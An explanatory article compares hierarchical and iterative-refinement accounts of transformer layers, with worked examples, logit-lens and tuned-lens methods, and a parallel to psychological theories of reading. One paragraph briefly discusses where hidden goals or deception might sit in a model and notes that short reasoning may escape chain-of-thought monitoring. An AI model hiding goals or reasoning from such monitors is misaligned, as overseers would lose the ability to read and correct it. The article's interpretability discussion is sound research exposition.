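# Do transformers build meaning from the bottom up or refine guesses across layers?

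## What happens in a transformer's layers, and two accounts of it

A transformer is a neural network that passes a sequence of text through a stack of layers. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls it the standard architecture for large language models. The basic task of such a model is to assign a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Systems like ChatGPT and Claude repeat this task to write answers one piece at a time.

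Researchers disagree about what each layer contributes. In the hierarchical account, each layer computes more abstract features from those below it, so an answer exists only after its parts do. In the refinement account, a complete prediction exists at every depth, and each layer improves it. The dispute began with networks that classify images and resembles an older dispute among psychologists about how people read.

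### One sentence through the layers

In the unfinished sentence "The report on the floods", the next word could well be "has" but not "have", since the subject is "report". The last word, "floods", is plural, so a model that used only that word would tend to predict "have".

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose this sentence is split into five tokens. An embedding table then gives each token a vector, which is a long list of numbers. For example, the model card of *Kimi K3*, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, lists a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, vectors of 7,168 numbers and 93 layers.

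From here on the model keeps a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. A layer has two parts. The first, attention, is the only one that moves information between positions, and it consists of several heads that work in parallel. At the position of "floods", a head computes a query vector from the residual stream there, and a key vector and a value vector from the stream at each position up to and including "floods". Each position's score is the dot product of the query with that position's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the value vectors, multiplies it by a matrix and adds the result to the stream at "floods". A head that put most of its weight on "report" could carry the information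 that the subject is singular to "floods", where the model has to predict the verb.

The second part, the feed-forward block (also called an MLP), works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes attention as routing and combining information, and feed-forward blocks as transforming features and recalling facts. A feature here is a property of the text that the model represents, usually as a direction in the residual stream. For example, one feature might be that the subject is singular.

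After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(logit(w)) / sum over all tokens v of exp(logit(v))

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit for "has" is 2 higher than the logit for "have", "has" is e^2, or about 7.4, times as probable. Computing these probabilities completes one forward pass. The system then picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and starts the next pass.

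### The residual sum

Write h(l) for the residual stream after l layers, and F_l for everything that the next layer computes from it. Then each layer performs the update

h(l+1) = h(l) + F_l(h(l))

and a model with L layers ends with

h(L) = h(0) + F_0(h(0)) + F_1(h(1)) + ... + F_{L-1}(h(L-1))

where h(0) holds the embeddings. The unembedding is a matrix multiplication, so it distributes over this sum. If u_w is its column for the token w, then at the final position

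logit(w) = h(0)·u_w + F_0(h(0))·u_w + ... + F_{L-1}(h(L-1))·u_w

Every layer therefore makes a definite contribution, positive or negative, to the score of every word. With invented numbers for the example, the embedding of "floods" might lower the score of "has" relative to "have" by 1, an attention head that draws on "report" might raise it by 2.5, and the feed-forward blocks together might raise it by 0.5, so "has" scores higher by 2. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) calculates such contributions in real models. In one sentence where GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, had to choose between "has" and "have", the paper traces the deciding contribution to the subject noun, which was also "report".

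The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most models apply before each part of a layer and again before the unembedding. The size of the rescaling depends on the whole vector, so the contributions are not strictly independent of one another. But for a fixed input, Barez and colleagues treat the rescaling as a common factor that reweights the contributions, and the decomposition remains a good approximation.

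The prediction can be written as a sum of the layers' contributions whether the layers correct a guess or assemble an answer part by part, so the sum does not prove the refinement account. Each F_l takes h(l) as its input, and h(l) contains the output of every layer below. The attention head may add its +2.5 only because an earlier layer had marked "report" as the subject. That earlier layer might be indispensable even if it adds nothing directly to the logit of "has".

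Two further properties of the stream bear on the dispute. First, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that what a layer adds stays in the stream until another layer cancels it. They saw hints that some heads and neurons do this by writing the negative of what they read. Second, a crude guess of sorts is available before the first layer has done anything. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding. It can at best learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Every larger model contains the same direct path from embedding to unembedding. After "floods", the guess from that path would presumably favour "have".

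Two of the newest models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, change the residual path, as Raschka notes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Kimi K3 uses "attention residuals", which replace the fixed sum with a learned weighting of earlier outputs (*Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, 2026). DeepSeek V4 widens the residual stream into several parallel streams and uses learned matrices to mix them between layers (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). The plain formula does not hold exactly for either model, but it does for GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, families that interpretability researchers often study.

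### What a position can read

The wiring between positions follows a strict rule. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, write it out as an equation. In the notation used here, with h(l, i) for the vector at position i after l layers:

h(l+1, i) depends only on h(l, 1), h(l, 2), ..., h(l, i)

At each layer, a position reads only what it and the earlier positions held at that depth. It cannot read later positions, so the vector at "report" will never contain anything about floods, however many layers it passes through. If the end of a sentence changes the meaning of its beginning, the model has to compute the new meaning at the end.

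A position also can't read results from deeper layers. Suppose the model computes something at "report" in layer 60. The position of "floods" can use it in layer 61 or above, but not in layers 1 to 60. This holds even when the model is writing word by word and processed "report" long before. Information can return to earlier layers only through the output, when a token the model has generated enters the next pass at the bottom, as an embedding. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about the reasoning text that models write before they answer. Each token also carries little information, since a choice among 160,000 tokens holds at most about 17 bits, while the vector behind it holds thousands of numbers.

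Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of this restriction in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*. They compared standard transformers with their own feedback design, in which every layer can attend to a blend of all layers' vectors from earlier positions. In one task, the model had to work out where a walker ended up after 100 random moves on a small grid (forward, turn left or turn right). The standard transformer was right 68% of the time and the feedback design 100%. In another, the models had to follow 100 simple program statements that changed the values of three variables. The standard transformer scored 33.7% and the feedback design 99.1%. Doubling the standard model from four layers to eight raised its score only to 47.4%. Fan and colleagues' explanation is that each update to a running state pushes the result up one layer, so the model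 eventually runs out of layers.

These were small models trained from scratch on toy tasks, and the limit doesn't apply to a model that can write down its intermediate results. Within a single forward pass, though, the number of layers still limits how long a chain of dependent steps can be, which matters most to the hierarchical account. Experimental designs that loosen the rule continue to appear, including the one in *The Recurrent Transformer* (2026).

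The vector at one position can also hold information about earlier words. DeLise and Cromelin gave five models a text that stated a secret code, followed by filler, and let them keep stored attention data for only the latest 512 positions. They asked for the code just after the data from its position had been dropped. Muse Glimmer 30B picked the right code out of four candidates in all 100 trials and Mistral 7B in 97, so the vectors at later positions must have carried it. Qwen2.5 0.5B, the smallest model, was right in 32, not far above the 25 expected from chance. Likewise, the vector at "floods" can hold a good deal about "report", so an experimenter who reads or replaces that vector may be reading or replacing information about both words.

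### Two accounts strict enough to test

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber set the two accounts against each other in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016), a paper on image classifiers. The received view, which they call the representation view, was that each layer forms a new level of abstraction: edges, then shapes, then objects. Their alternative was that a group of successive layers estimates the same features over and over, with less error each time. They gave this a precise form. Let A be the value that a feature finally reaches, and a_k the estimate of it at layer k. Averaged over many inputs, the error should be zero at every layer in the group:

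E[a_k - A] = 0

while its spread shrinks with depth. In a 50-layer image network, run on 5,000 pictures, the average error did stay close to zero in three of the four groups of layers and the spread fell within each group. In the fourth group the early estimates came out too low.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, arrived at a second formal version by expanding the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. To first order,

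Loss(h(L)) ≈ Loss(h(l)) + sum over j from l to L-1 of F_j(h(j)) · gradient of Loss at h(j)

The sum shrinks when each layer's output points against the gradient, that is, in the direction that lowers the error. Training therefore pushes each layer to adjust the vector it receives slightly in that direction. The approximation is good only when these adjustments are small. It doesn't cover layers that rewrite the vector wholesale, which are where one would expect new features to be built.

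For language models, the natural thing to refine is the next-token prediction. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes this refinement as a series of context-dependent updates to one shared state vector.

Both accounts have weak versions that nothing could refute. Multiplying any intermediate vector by the unembedding gives some distribution over words, so "there is a prediction at every layer" is true of any transformer, even one with random weights. So is "the layers build on each other", because later layers always compute from earlier ones. To be worth testing, the refinement account must include the claims that the early prediction already carries information about the final one, that each layer on average brings it closer, and that the later layers start from that early prediction and correct it. The hierarchical account must specify intermediate results,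 such as "the subject is singular", and include the claims that the model gets beyond surface guesswork only after computing them and that changing them changes the answer accordingly.

| Test | Hierarchical account | Refinement account |
|---|---|---|
| Read a prediction at an early layer (the logit lens is one way) | No sign of the answer, beyond surface guesses, until its parts exist; then a fast rise | A rough version of the final prediction from early on, closer with each layer |
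| Remove or reorder layers | Later layers lose the input they need, and the answer fails | A small loss for each missing correction; neighbouring layers can trade places |
| Follow features across layers | New, more abstract features keep appearing, each computed from earlier ones | The same features persist over many layers, and their values become more accurate |
| Alter an intermediate result | The answer changes to fit the altered part | Later layers pull the prediction back towards the original answer |

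None of these tests is decisive alone. Persistence of features is the weakest, because the residual stream preserves whatever no layer cancels. A feature marking a singular subject, for example, may remain for thirty layers after its only use. To distinguish the accounts, researchers need to check whether new kinds of feature appear alongside the old ones. Removing a layer is also inconclusive because, as *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) notes, later layers can compensate for a missing earlier one. The paper counts this self-repair as support for iterative refinement, but self-repair also means that a layer whose removal causes only a small loss may still do substantial work in the intact model.

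Where to look for a model's goals, or for deception, depends on which account is right. If layers construct answers, a hidden goal would be an intermediate result, which someone reading only the prediction could miss. If layers refine guesses, an early readout might show an inclination that later layers correct. Korbak and colleagues add that a long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through the generated text, while a short one may not appear there at all.

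The answer may well be a mixture of the two accounts, as earlier research on image networks suggested. Greff and colleagues proposed stages, with refinement inside each stage and a jump in abstraction between them. Jastrzębski and colleagues found a division by depth. In networks with few other places to build new features, the first layers changed the vector drastically and performance collapsed without them, while most of the higher layers made small corrections that the network could do without. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reviews several similar proposals for language models. One has four phases, in which the model joins word pieces together, builds features, gathers candidate predictions and finally sharpens them.

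A model might also do both at once, for different things. In "The report on the floods" it could build up the subject's grammatical number step by step while refining an initial guess that some common verb comes next. Image networks had visible boundaries, since Greff and colleagues placed the jumps where the vectors change size. But every layer of a standard transformer has the same width, so researchers have to find any boundaries by experiment.

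## How psychologists have explained reading

Decades before anyone built a transformer, psychologists had a similar disagreement about how people read. A skilled adult turns marks on a page into meaning at roughly four words a second. The question was how far the marks determine that meaning step by step, and how far an expected meaning guides what the reader sees.

### Decoding or guessing

*One Second of Reading* (Gough, 1972) describes reading as a sequence of steps from print to meaning. The eye forms a brief image of the print. A "scanner" identifies the letters one by one, and a "decoder" turns them into an abstract code for speech sounds. The reader uses that code to find the word and its meaning in a mental dictionary. Finally, the reader combines the words into sentences. A child starting to read knows many words from speech but lacks the scanner and the decoder.

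In later work, Gough still separated decoding from comprehension. He and Tunmer proposed in *Decoding, Reading, and Reading Disability* that reading ability equals decoding multiplied by comprehension, so a person who entirely lacks one cannot read, however good the other is. The formula describes differences between readers, but it doesn't specify the order in which decoding and comprehension happen within a reader.

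Kenneth Goodman took nearly the opposite view in a 1967 article that called reading a "psycholinguistic guessing game". In Goodman's theory, readers use grammar, meaning and general knowledge to predict what comes next. They sample just enough print to confirm the prediction, and go back if it fails. When the context strongly limits what a word could be, its first consonant may be enough, so a reader who glimpsed a "c" after "The farmer milked the" could move on. Goodman's evidence included a study in which children read words more accurately in a story than they had in a list. But the children had just practised the words, and later replications found no benefit when the story did not immediately follow the list.

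Gough's chain resembles the hierarchical account of transformers, since the reader gets a word's meaning only after processing its letters and sounds. In Goodman's theory, the reader makes a whole guess early and then uses evidence to correct it, which resembles the refinement account.

In 1977 David Rumelhart proposed a model of reading in which bottom-up and top-down processing happen at once. *Interactive Activation and Mutual Constraint Satisfaction in Perception and Cognition* (McClelland, Mirman and colleagues, 2014) describes its central part as a kind of blackboard that holds estimates of how probable each letter, word and phrase is. Specialised processes work on it in parallel. If the first letter looks like C and the last like T, a process that uses knowledge of vocabulary can raise the estimate for an A between them, because CAT is a word. Seeing a picture of a cat a moment earlier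 can raise the estimate for CAT further. Rumelhart also printed the same handwritten shape in two sentences, and people read it as "went" in the first and "event" in the second.

### What happened to the guessing theory

Eye-tracking studies gave strong evidence against Goodman's claim that readers sample only a little of the print. Skilled readers look directly at most content words, such as nouns and verbs, and get little meaning from words they aren't looking at directly. Context affects how long they look, since they spend less time on predictable words, but they still look at most of those words.

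The theory also predicted that context should help better readers more. Frank Smith, whose book *Understanding Reading* took a position close to Goodman's, held that good readers become good at recognising words by relying on context. Keith Stanovich recalled testing this prediction in an early collaboration with Richard West, in an interview for the Society for Research in Child Development. Research found instead that weaker readers depended more on context to recognise words. Stanovich stressed that this concerned recognising a word, which is separate from understanding a passage.

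Stanovich's interactive-compensatory model of 1980 explained the pattern. It kept Rumelhart's idea that several sources of knowledge work together, and added that a reader who is weak in one relies more on the others. A child who struggles to decode "floods" may guess it from "rain" earlier in the sentence. An adult recognises it from the letters before a guess would help much. So heavy use of context can be a sign of slow decoding.

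Some researchers still defend a modified version of Goodman's idea. In *All Language Understanding is a Psycholinguistic Guessing Game*, Bever connects it with analysis by synthesis, the theory that people understand a sentence by generating a possible structure for it and checking that structure against the input. Readers could do this even if they looked at every word, so the eye-tracking evidence doesn't refute this version.

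### An unclear letter in WORK

Psychologists have known since the 1880s that people identify letters more accurately in briefly flashed words than in random strings. But the early experiments couldn't show whether knowing a word helps someone see its letters, because they asked people to report all the letters, and people could have seen part of a word and guessed the rest.

In 1969, Gerald Reicher ran an experiment that controlled for guessing. He flashed a word, a random string of letters or a single letter, covered it with a patterned mask, and asked which of two letters had been in a given position. After WORK, for example, the choice might be between D and K. Both make a word, so knowing English does not help with the guess. People were still more accurate with words than with random strings or single letters. This result, called the word superiority effect, is hard to explain if readers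 finish identifying the letters before the word has any influence.

In *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception*, McClelland and Rumelhart (1981) built a computer model to explain these effects. The model has a node for each of 1,179 four-letter words and a node for each letter in each of the four positions. Visible strokes excite the letters they fit and inhibit the others. Each letter excites the words that contain it in that position and inhibits the rest. Words inhibit one another, and active words send excitation back down to their letters.

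In one run the paper presents WORK with part of the last letter missing, so that the visible strokes fit K and R equally well. Each node has an activation between -0.2 and 1, and only nodes above zero affect others. If n is the net input to a node and its resting level is zero, then for positive n

new activation = a - 0.07a + n(1 - a)

The second term is decay, and the factor (1 - a) keeps the activation from exceeding 1. Suppose W, O and R in the first three positions each have an activation of 0.3, K and R in the fourth each have 0.2, and all words are still at zero. These starting values are invented, but the weights come from the paper, which uses 0.07 for a letter that fits the word and 0.04 for one that conflicts with it.

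| Word | Excitation from matching letters | Inhibition from conflicting letters | Net input |
|---|---|---|---|
| WORK | 0.07 × (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.077 | 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.008 | 0.069 |
| WORD | 0.07 × (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 0.063 | 0.04 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.016 | 0.047 |
| WEAK | 0.07 × (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.035 | 0.04 × (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.032 | 0.003 |
| WEAR | 0.07 × (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.035 | 0.04 × (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.032 | 0.003 |

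Since the words started at zero, these net inputs are also their new activations. If ten visible strokes fit each of K and R, and each stroke contributes 0.005, both letters rise to 0.226 during the same cycle.

On the next cycle, the words begin sending feedback to the letters, with a weight of 0.30. Counting only these four words, K receives 0.30 × (0.069 + 0.003) = 0.0216 from WORK and WEAK, while R receives 0.30 × 0.003 = 0.0009 from WEAR. Each letter also receives 0.05 from the strokes, which brings K to 0.266 and R to 0.250. K is ahead because it received more feedback from the words.

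The gap between K and R then grows, because a stronger K excites WORK, and WORK inhibits its rivals. WORD, which fits most of the evidence, rises at first and then drops below its resting level. A letter stops changing when decay balances input, which gives a = n / (n + 0.07), where a is the letter's activation and n is its input. With WORK at 0.8, the level it reaches in the paper's run, K receives 0.05 from the strokes and 0.24 from WORK, and settles at about 0.81. R receives only the 0.05 from the strokes and settles at about 0.42. McClelland and Rumelhart likewise report K heading for 0.8 and R staying well below it.

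R keeps some activation because the 1981 simulations set inhibition between letters to zero. It ends up less active than K only because no word supports it. In their later description of this example, McClelland and colleagues instead say that K suppresses R directly.

The model turns activations into answers by taking a running average of each letter's activation, multiplying it by 10 and applying the softmax formula that a transformer applies to its logits. At the settled values, K is about 49 (e^3.9) times as likely as R to be the answer.

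The same feedback explains Reicher's result. With a clear display and a mask, every stroke is visible, but only briefly. The running average changes slowly, so a letter that is active only briefly may never be reported. Feedback from a word makes its letters more active before the mask removes them. In a 1973 experiment of this kind by Johnston and McClelland, people were right 80% of the time for letters in words and 65% for letters among number signs. The model scored 81% and 66%. The fit was poorer with a dim display and a blank mask, where people scored 78% and 73% and the model scored 78% and 68%.

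The close match is less impressive than it looks, because McClelland and Rumelhart searched for weights that would reproduce the results of known experiments. But they used the same weights for all of those experiments and varied only the visibility of the strokes and the timing of the mask. The model also explains, without rules of pronunciation, why people see letters better in MAVE, which is not a word, than in a random string. MAVE activates 16 words, most of which share three letters with it, as HAVE and GAVE do, and together these words raise the activation of its letters.

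A 1978 study by Johnston also counts against a simple guessing explanation. If the display has to be a word, only S, C or W can come before HIP, while 12 to 14 letters can come before INK, so a reader who guessed from context should do better with HIP. Johnston found no such advantage in a carefully controlled study with a clear display and a patterned mask.

### Is feedback necessary?

The word superiority effect shows that knowledge of words affects decisions about letters, but it leaves open whether that knowledge has to be sent back to the letter level. Norris, McQueen and Cutler (2000), in *Feedback on feedback on feedback*, maintained against their critics that recognising spoken words never requires feedback. Once the word level has found the word that best fits the evidence, sending the result back adds no new evidence about the sounds. It might even do harm by replacing the sound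 the speaker produced with an expected one.

Norris and colleagues' own model, Merge, passes information forward only. It first analyzes the sounds, then a separate stage uses both that analysis and the words to determine which sound was there. If a model of this kind were applied to WORK, K and R would stay tied at the letter level permanently, and the decision stage would select K because WORK is the best word. Norris and colleagues consider Merge simpler than the interactive models and a better explanation of the data.

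McClelland, who defended feedback, later conceded that the 1981 model failed to fit some data that simple Bayesian models, which combine evidence by the rules of probability, captured easily. Rumelhart's 1977 proposal had used probabilities explicitly, but the 1981 model dropped them. In 2014, McClelland and colleagues published a revised version, the multinomial interactive activation model, which ties the exchange between levels to Bayesian inference. They attributed the errors to details of the early models, not to feedback itself. They argue that when every part of an input is ambiguous, the parts have to constrain one another, and that two-way connections let the brain do this quickly.

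A forward-only model and a model with feedback can both choose K, so people's choices alone may not be enough to tell which model is right. McClelland and colleagues also cite brain recordings, which they interpret as evidence for interaction.

### Surprisal

Surprisal theory sets the question of mechanism aside and asks how much effort each word should take. John Hale proposed in 2001, and Roger Levy developed in 2008, the idea that the effort is proportional to the word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it:

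surprisal(w) = -log2 p(w | earlier words)

Suppose that after "The report on the floods" a reader expects "was" with probability 1/4 and "blamed" with probability 1/64. Their surprisals are 2 bits and 6 bits. If each bit added 4 milliseconds of reading time (an invented figure), "blamed" would take 16 milliseconds longer to read than "was".

Levy gave a reason to expect this. In his theory, the reader has assigned a probability to every way the whole sentence could go. The word "blamed" eliminates all the versions without it in that position, which had 63/64 of the probability. The reader then multiplies each remaining probability by 64 so that they add up to one again. Relative entropy, the standard measure of the distance between the new distribution and the old one, is the logarithm of that factor. Here it is log2 64 = 6 bits, which equals the surprisal. On this theory, a word is hard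 to read to the extent that it changes the reader's beliefs about the sentence.

Prediction plays a different role in this theory than in Goodman's. The reader still looks at the word, but has already assigned probabilities to many candidates rather than guessing one. The theory also fits language models unusually well, because their training minimises the average surprisal of the next token. Researchers can calculate surprisals from any model that outputs probabilities and compare them with reading times, even layer by layer. But a good match would not by itself show how either the model or the reader arrived at the probabilities.

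### How far the comparison holds

Refining a guess across a transformer's layers looks more like Merge, in which a later stage combines two kinds of evidence without changing the earlier analysis. It is not top-down processing in the psychologists' sense, because later layers cannot send anything back to earlier ones within a forward pass.

The difference is smaller than it first appears. In the interactive activation model, each new activation is the old one plus a change computed from the current activations. A transformer's layers update the residual stream in the same way. A programmer could write out forty cycles of the model as forty layers with identical weights, each holding all the letter and word nodes. The network would still settle on WORK, with every connection running forward. A real transformer could do something similar if a later layer corrected a feature that an earlier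 one had written into the stream, but its layers have different weights and their number is fixed in advance. Experiments would have to show whether training produces such corrections.

A further limit is that a standard language model can't use later tokens to revise the vectors at earlier ones, whereas all four letters in the 1981 model influence one another. If the letters of ?ORK were separate tokens, the last three couldn't help identify the unclear first letter at its own position. Rumelhart's blackboard and the residual stream are both shared stores that many processes read and change, but Rumelhart's processes can return to an entry repeatedly, while each layer writes to a given position once.

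The tasks differ too. Gough, Goodman, and McClelland and Rumelhart were all explaining how a reader identifies the word in front of them, whereas a transformer receives each token intact and has to predict the next one. At "floods", an early layer might favour "have" as the next word while representing "floods" accurately. That would be a poor prediction rather than a misperception like reading K as R. A word with two meanings, such as "bank", is a closer parallel to an unclear letter, because the model has to interpret it from context.

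Some of the psychologists' questions still apply to transformers, including whether several candidates stay active at once. Softmax gives every token some probability at any layer, so the test is whether the most probable candidates fit the context. WORD and WORK are plausible candidates given the visible letters, but GILL is not.

We can also ask when context starts to have an effect. In the WORK run, feedback begins to separate K from R at about the fourth cycle, just before WEAK and WEAR separate. In a transformer, a researcher can change an earlier word and find the first layer where the prediction changes. But depth is only a rough substitute for time, because a reader can linger on a hard word or look back, while a standard transformer runs every token through the same number of layers.

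Psychologists' models of reading can also involve an early guess that is later revised. In one model, the activation of WORD rises and then falls as WORK takes over. Readers have to make a similar change with garden-path sentences, which invite a wrong interpretation at first. If a transformer's earlier layers favoured one continuation and its later layers favoured another, that would fit the refinement account. It wouldn't rule out the hierarchical account, because the model with WORD and WORK also has separate levels for strokes, letters and words.

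## Reading a prediction at every layer with the logit lens and the tuned lens

If a transformer makes an early guess and then revises it, the guess should be visible before the last layer. A blog post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, *interpreting GPT* (2020), introduced a simple way to look for one. It takes the residual stream after an intermediate layer and applies the model's own last step to it, as if the remaining layers did not exist. The method is called the logit lens:

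LogitLens(h(l)) = LayerNorm(h(l)) · U

Here U is the unembedding matrix and LayerNorm is the rescaling before it. At every layer, softmax then turns the scores into a probability for each token.

### What appeared at each depth in GPT-2

The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. When it processed the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3, the readouts tended to start as nonsense in the earliest layers, then become shallow guesses with the right part of speech or style, then better guesses. After "GPT-3, an", intermediate layers favoured words like "enormous" and "massive". After "aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", but the final output was the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", intermediate layers favoured "million" and the final output was a comma, but the real text continued with "billion". The readouts therefore approach the model's final output,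 even when that output is wrong.

The model had usually narrowed the candidates sharply by the middle layers, even if their order still changed. nostalgebraist concluded that GPT-2 forms a "pretty good guess" somewhere in the middle and that later layers refine it, which is close to the refinement account in its pure form.

Two examples in the same post fit it less well. One text used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then began to repeat it. The model correctly predicted "plasma" the second time, but the word ranked low until the very last layers. Another text kept repeating itself, and the lower half of the network showed no sign of the pattern even after several rounds. In both cases the model could easily have made a rough guess by copying, but no such guess appeared in the early layers.

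To compare whole distributions, the post used relative entropy, also called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q it is

KL(p || q) = sum over all tokens w of p(w) × log2(p(w) / q(w))

The measure is zero when the two distributions are identical. By this measure, the readout after one layer was much closer to the final output than the bare input was, and later layers closed the rest of the gap smoothly. This suggested that GPT-2 discards its input almost at once, but the jump was far smaller when measured from the input side, as commenters had suggested doing. Many input tokens kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, and the first "plasma" stayed especially high, which may be how the model could copy it later. So the stream seems to hold both a prediction and a record of the input.

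### A worked example with three words

Suppose that the vocabulary contains only "has", "have" and "of", and that the stream at "floods" in "The report on the floods" has only two numbers. Let the columns of the unembedding be

u_has = (1, 1), u_have = (1, -1), u_of = (-1, 0)

The first number separates the verbs from "of", and the second separates singular from plural. The stream starts at (0, -1), because "floods" is plural. Layer 1 adds (1, 0), which favours verbs. Layer 2 adds (0, 2), which encodes that the subject, "report", is singular. Without normalisation, each logit is a dot product. After layer 1, for example, "have" scores 1 × 1 + (-1) × (-1) = 2.

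| Point in the model | Vector | Logits (has, have, of) | P(has) | P(have) | P(of) | KL from final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, -1) | -1, 1, 0 | 9.0% | 66.5% | 24.5% | 2.33 bits |
| After layer 1 | (1, -1) | 0, 2, -1 | 11.4% | 84.4% | 4.2% | 2.11 bits |
| After layer 2 | (1, 1) | 2, 0, -1 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% | 0 bits |

The KL divergence falls at each layer, even though layer 1 makes the model more confident in the wrong verb. A falling KL divergence therefore does not show that every layer moves the model toward the correct verb.

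Both accounts can also explain this table. Layer 2 may have corrected a guess of "have", or "has" may have become available only once the model had computed the subject's grammatical number. The lens shows when the probabilities changed, but not what information layer 2 depended on to write (0, 2).

The method also relies on all layers using the same coordinates. If layer 1 left the two numbers in the opposite order, as (-1, 1), and layer 2 then added (2, 0), the final vector would still be (1, 1). But the logit lens after layer 1 would give "of" a probability of 71%.

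nostalgebraist offered two reasons why GPT-2 mostly avoids this. A residual layer leaves the stream as it is unless it has learned to change it. Training also penalises the squares of the weights, which favours many small changes over a single large one. If a change of size 1 needs a weight of size 1, making it in one layer costs 1, while spreading it evenly over 48 layers costs 48 × (1/48)^2, or 1/48.

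### How feed-forward blocks promote words

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, examined how these distributions change. They wrote the output of a feed-forward block as a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

FFN(x) = m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + ... + m_n v_n, where m_i = f(x · k_i)

The value vectors v_i are the same for every text. The coefficient m_i depends on how well the stream x matches a "key" vector k_i, and f is the block's nonlinear function. Before softmax rescales the probabilities to add up to one, adding m_i v_i to the stream multiplies the probability of each word w by

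exp(m_i × (u_w · v_i))

In the three-word example, a value vector (0.5, 0) with a coefficient of 2 would produce layer 1's entire update. It would multiply the unnormalized probabilities of both verbs by e, or about 2.7, and divide that of "of" by the same amount.

Geva and colleagues tested whether value vectors promote recognisable groups of words. Graduate students searched for patterns in the 30 highest-scoring tokens of each of 120 randomly chosen value vectors from a 12-layer GPT-2. One vector promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". The students could assign 37% of the top tokens to a pattern, compared with 16% for randomly generated vectors. In a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, the figures were 55% and 23%.

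A word can reach first place because the block raises its score or lowers its rivals' scores. Geva and colleagues looked at the ten value vectors with the most weight in each update of a 24-layer GPT-2. When an update put the model's final choice in first place for good, those vectors gave that word a mean score of 1.3, and the highest of the ten scores averaged 8.5. When a leading word lost first place, the vectors gave it a mean score of 0.1, so leading words mostly fell because other words overtook them. The exception was in the last two layers, where some vectors sharply lowered the leading word's score.

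The vectors also affect what the model writes. Geva and colleagues switched on ten vectors that promote words such as "safe" and "thank". On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, this cut the share of toxic completions from 58.5% to 30.8%, with a modest loss in prediction quality.

Promotion is a plausible mechanism for refinement, because each block can shift an existing distribution towards some words. But Geva and colleagues studied the blocks' outputs, while the hierarchical account depends mostly on what inputs the blocks need to produce them.

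### From the logit lens to the tuned lens

The logit lens works much worse on some other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and a small version of Meta's OPT, the lens's top prediction at more than half of the layers was often the token the model had just read rather than a plausible next token.

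They also found that the logit lens is systematically biased. They averaged each word's probability over many texts, for both the lens and the final output. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by about 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. For comparison, the final outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by 0.0068 bits.

Belrose and colleagues argue that such readouts cannot be treated as beliefs that the model updates on new evidence, because a rational reasoner doesn't expect to change its mind in a known direction. For instance, an early readout that favours frequent words might reflect the lens rather than the model's guess.

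They suggest two causes. First, the logit lens replaces the outputs of all later layers with zero, but the model may rely on those outputs having an average far from zero. Second, layers represent features slightly differently. A few entries of the residual stream vary enormously at some layers but not at others, and the correlations between entries gradually change with depth.

The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, which Belrose and colleagues call a translator:

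TunedLens_l(h) = LogitLens(A_l h + b_l)

A_l is a square matrix and b_l a vector. In the variant of the toy example where layer 1 swaps the two numbers, A_l could swap them back. If later layers always added the same vector, b_l could supply it. Training leaves the model itself unchanged and adjusts A_l and b_l to minimise the average of

KL(final output || TunedLens_l(h(l)))

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the actual next word, so it gains nothing from learning facts about language that the model lacks. It might still learn to predict what later layers will compute, a criticism that work on the newer Jacobian lens discusses.

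In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the text better at every layer. Its predictions tended to improve smoothly from layer to layer.

Belrose and colleagues then tested whether a translator trained on one layer of Pythia 12B would work on others. It worked on nearby layers with only a small loss. This is better evidence for refinement than the smooth improvement, because it suggests that neighbouring layers store the prediction in nearly the same form. A network that built a new representation at every layer would need a new translator for each one. But the loss was generally larger between layers whose statistics differed more.

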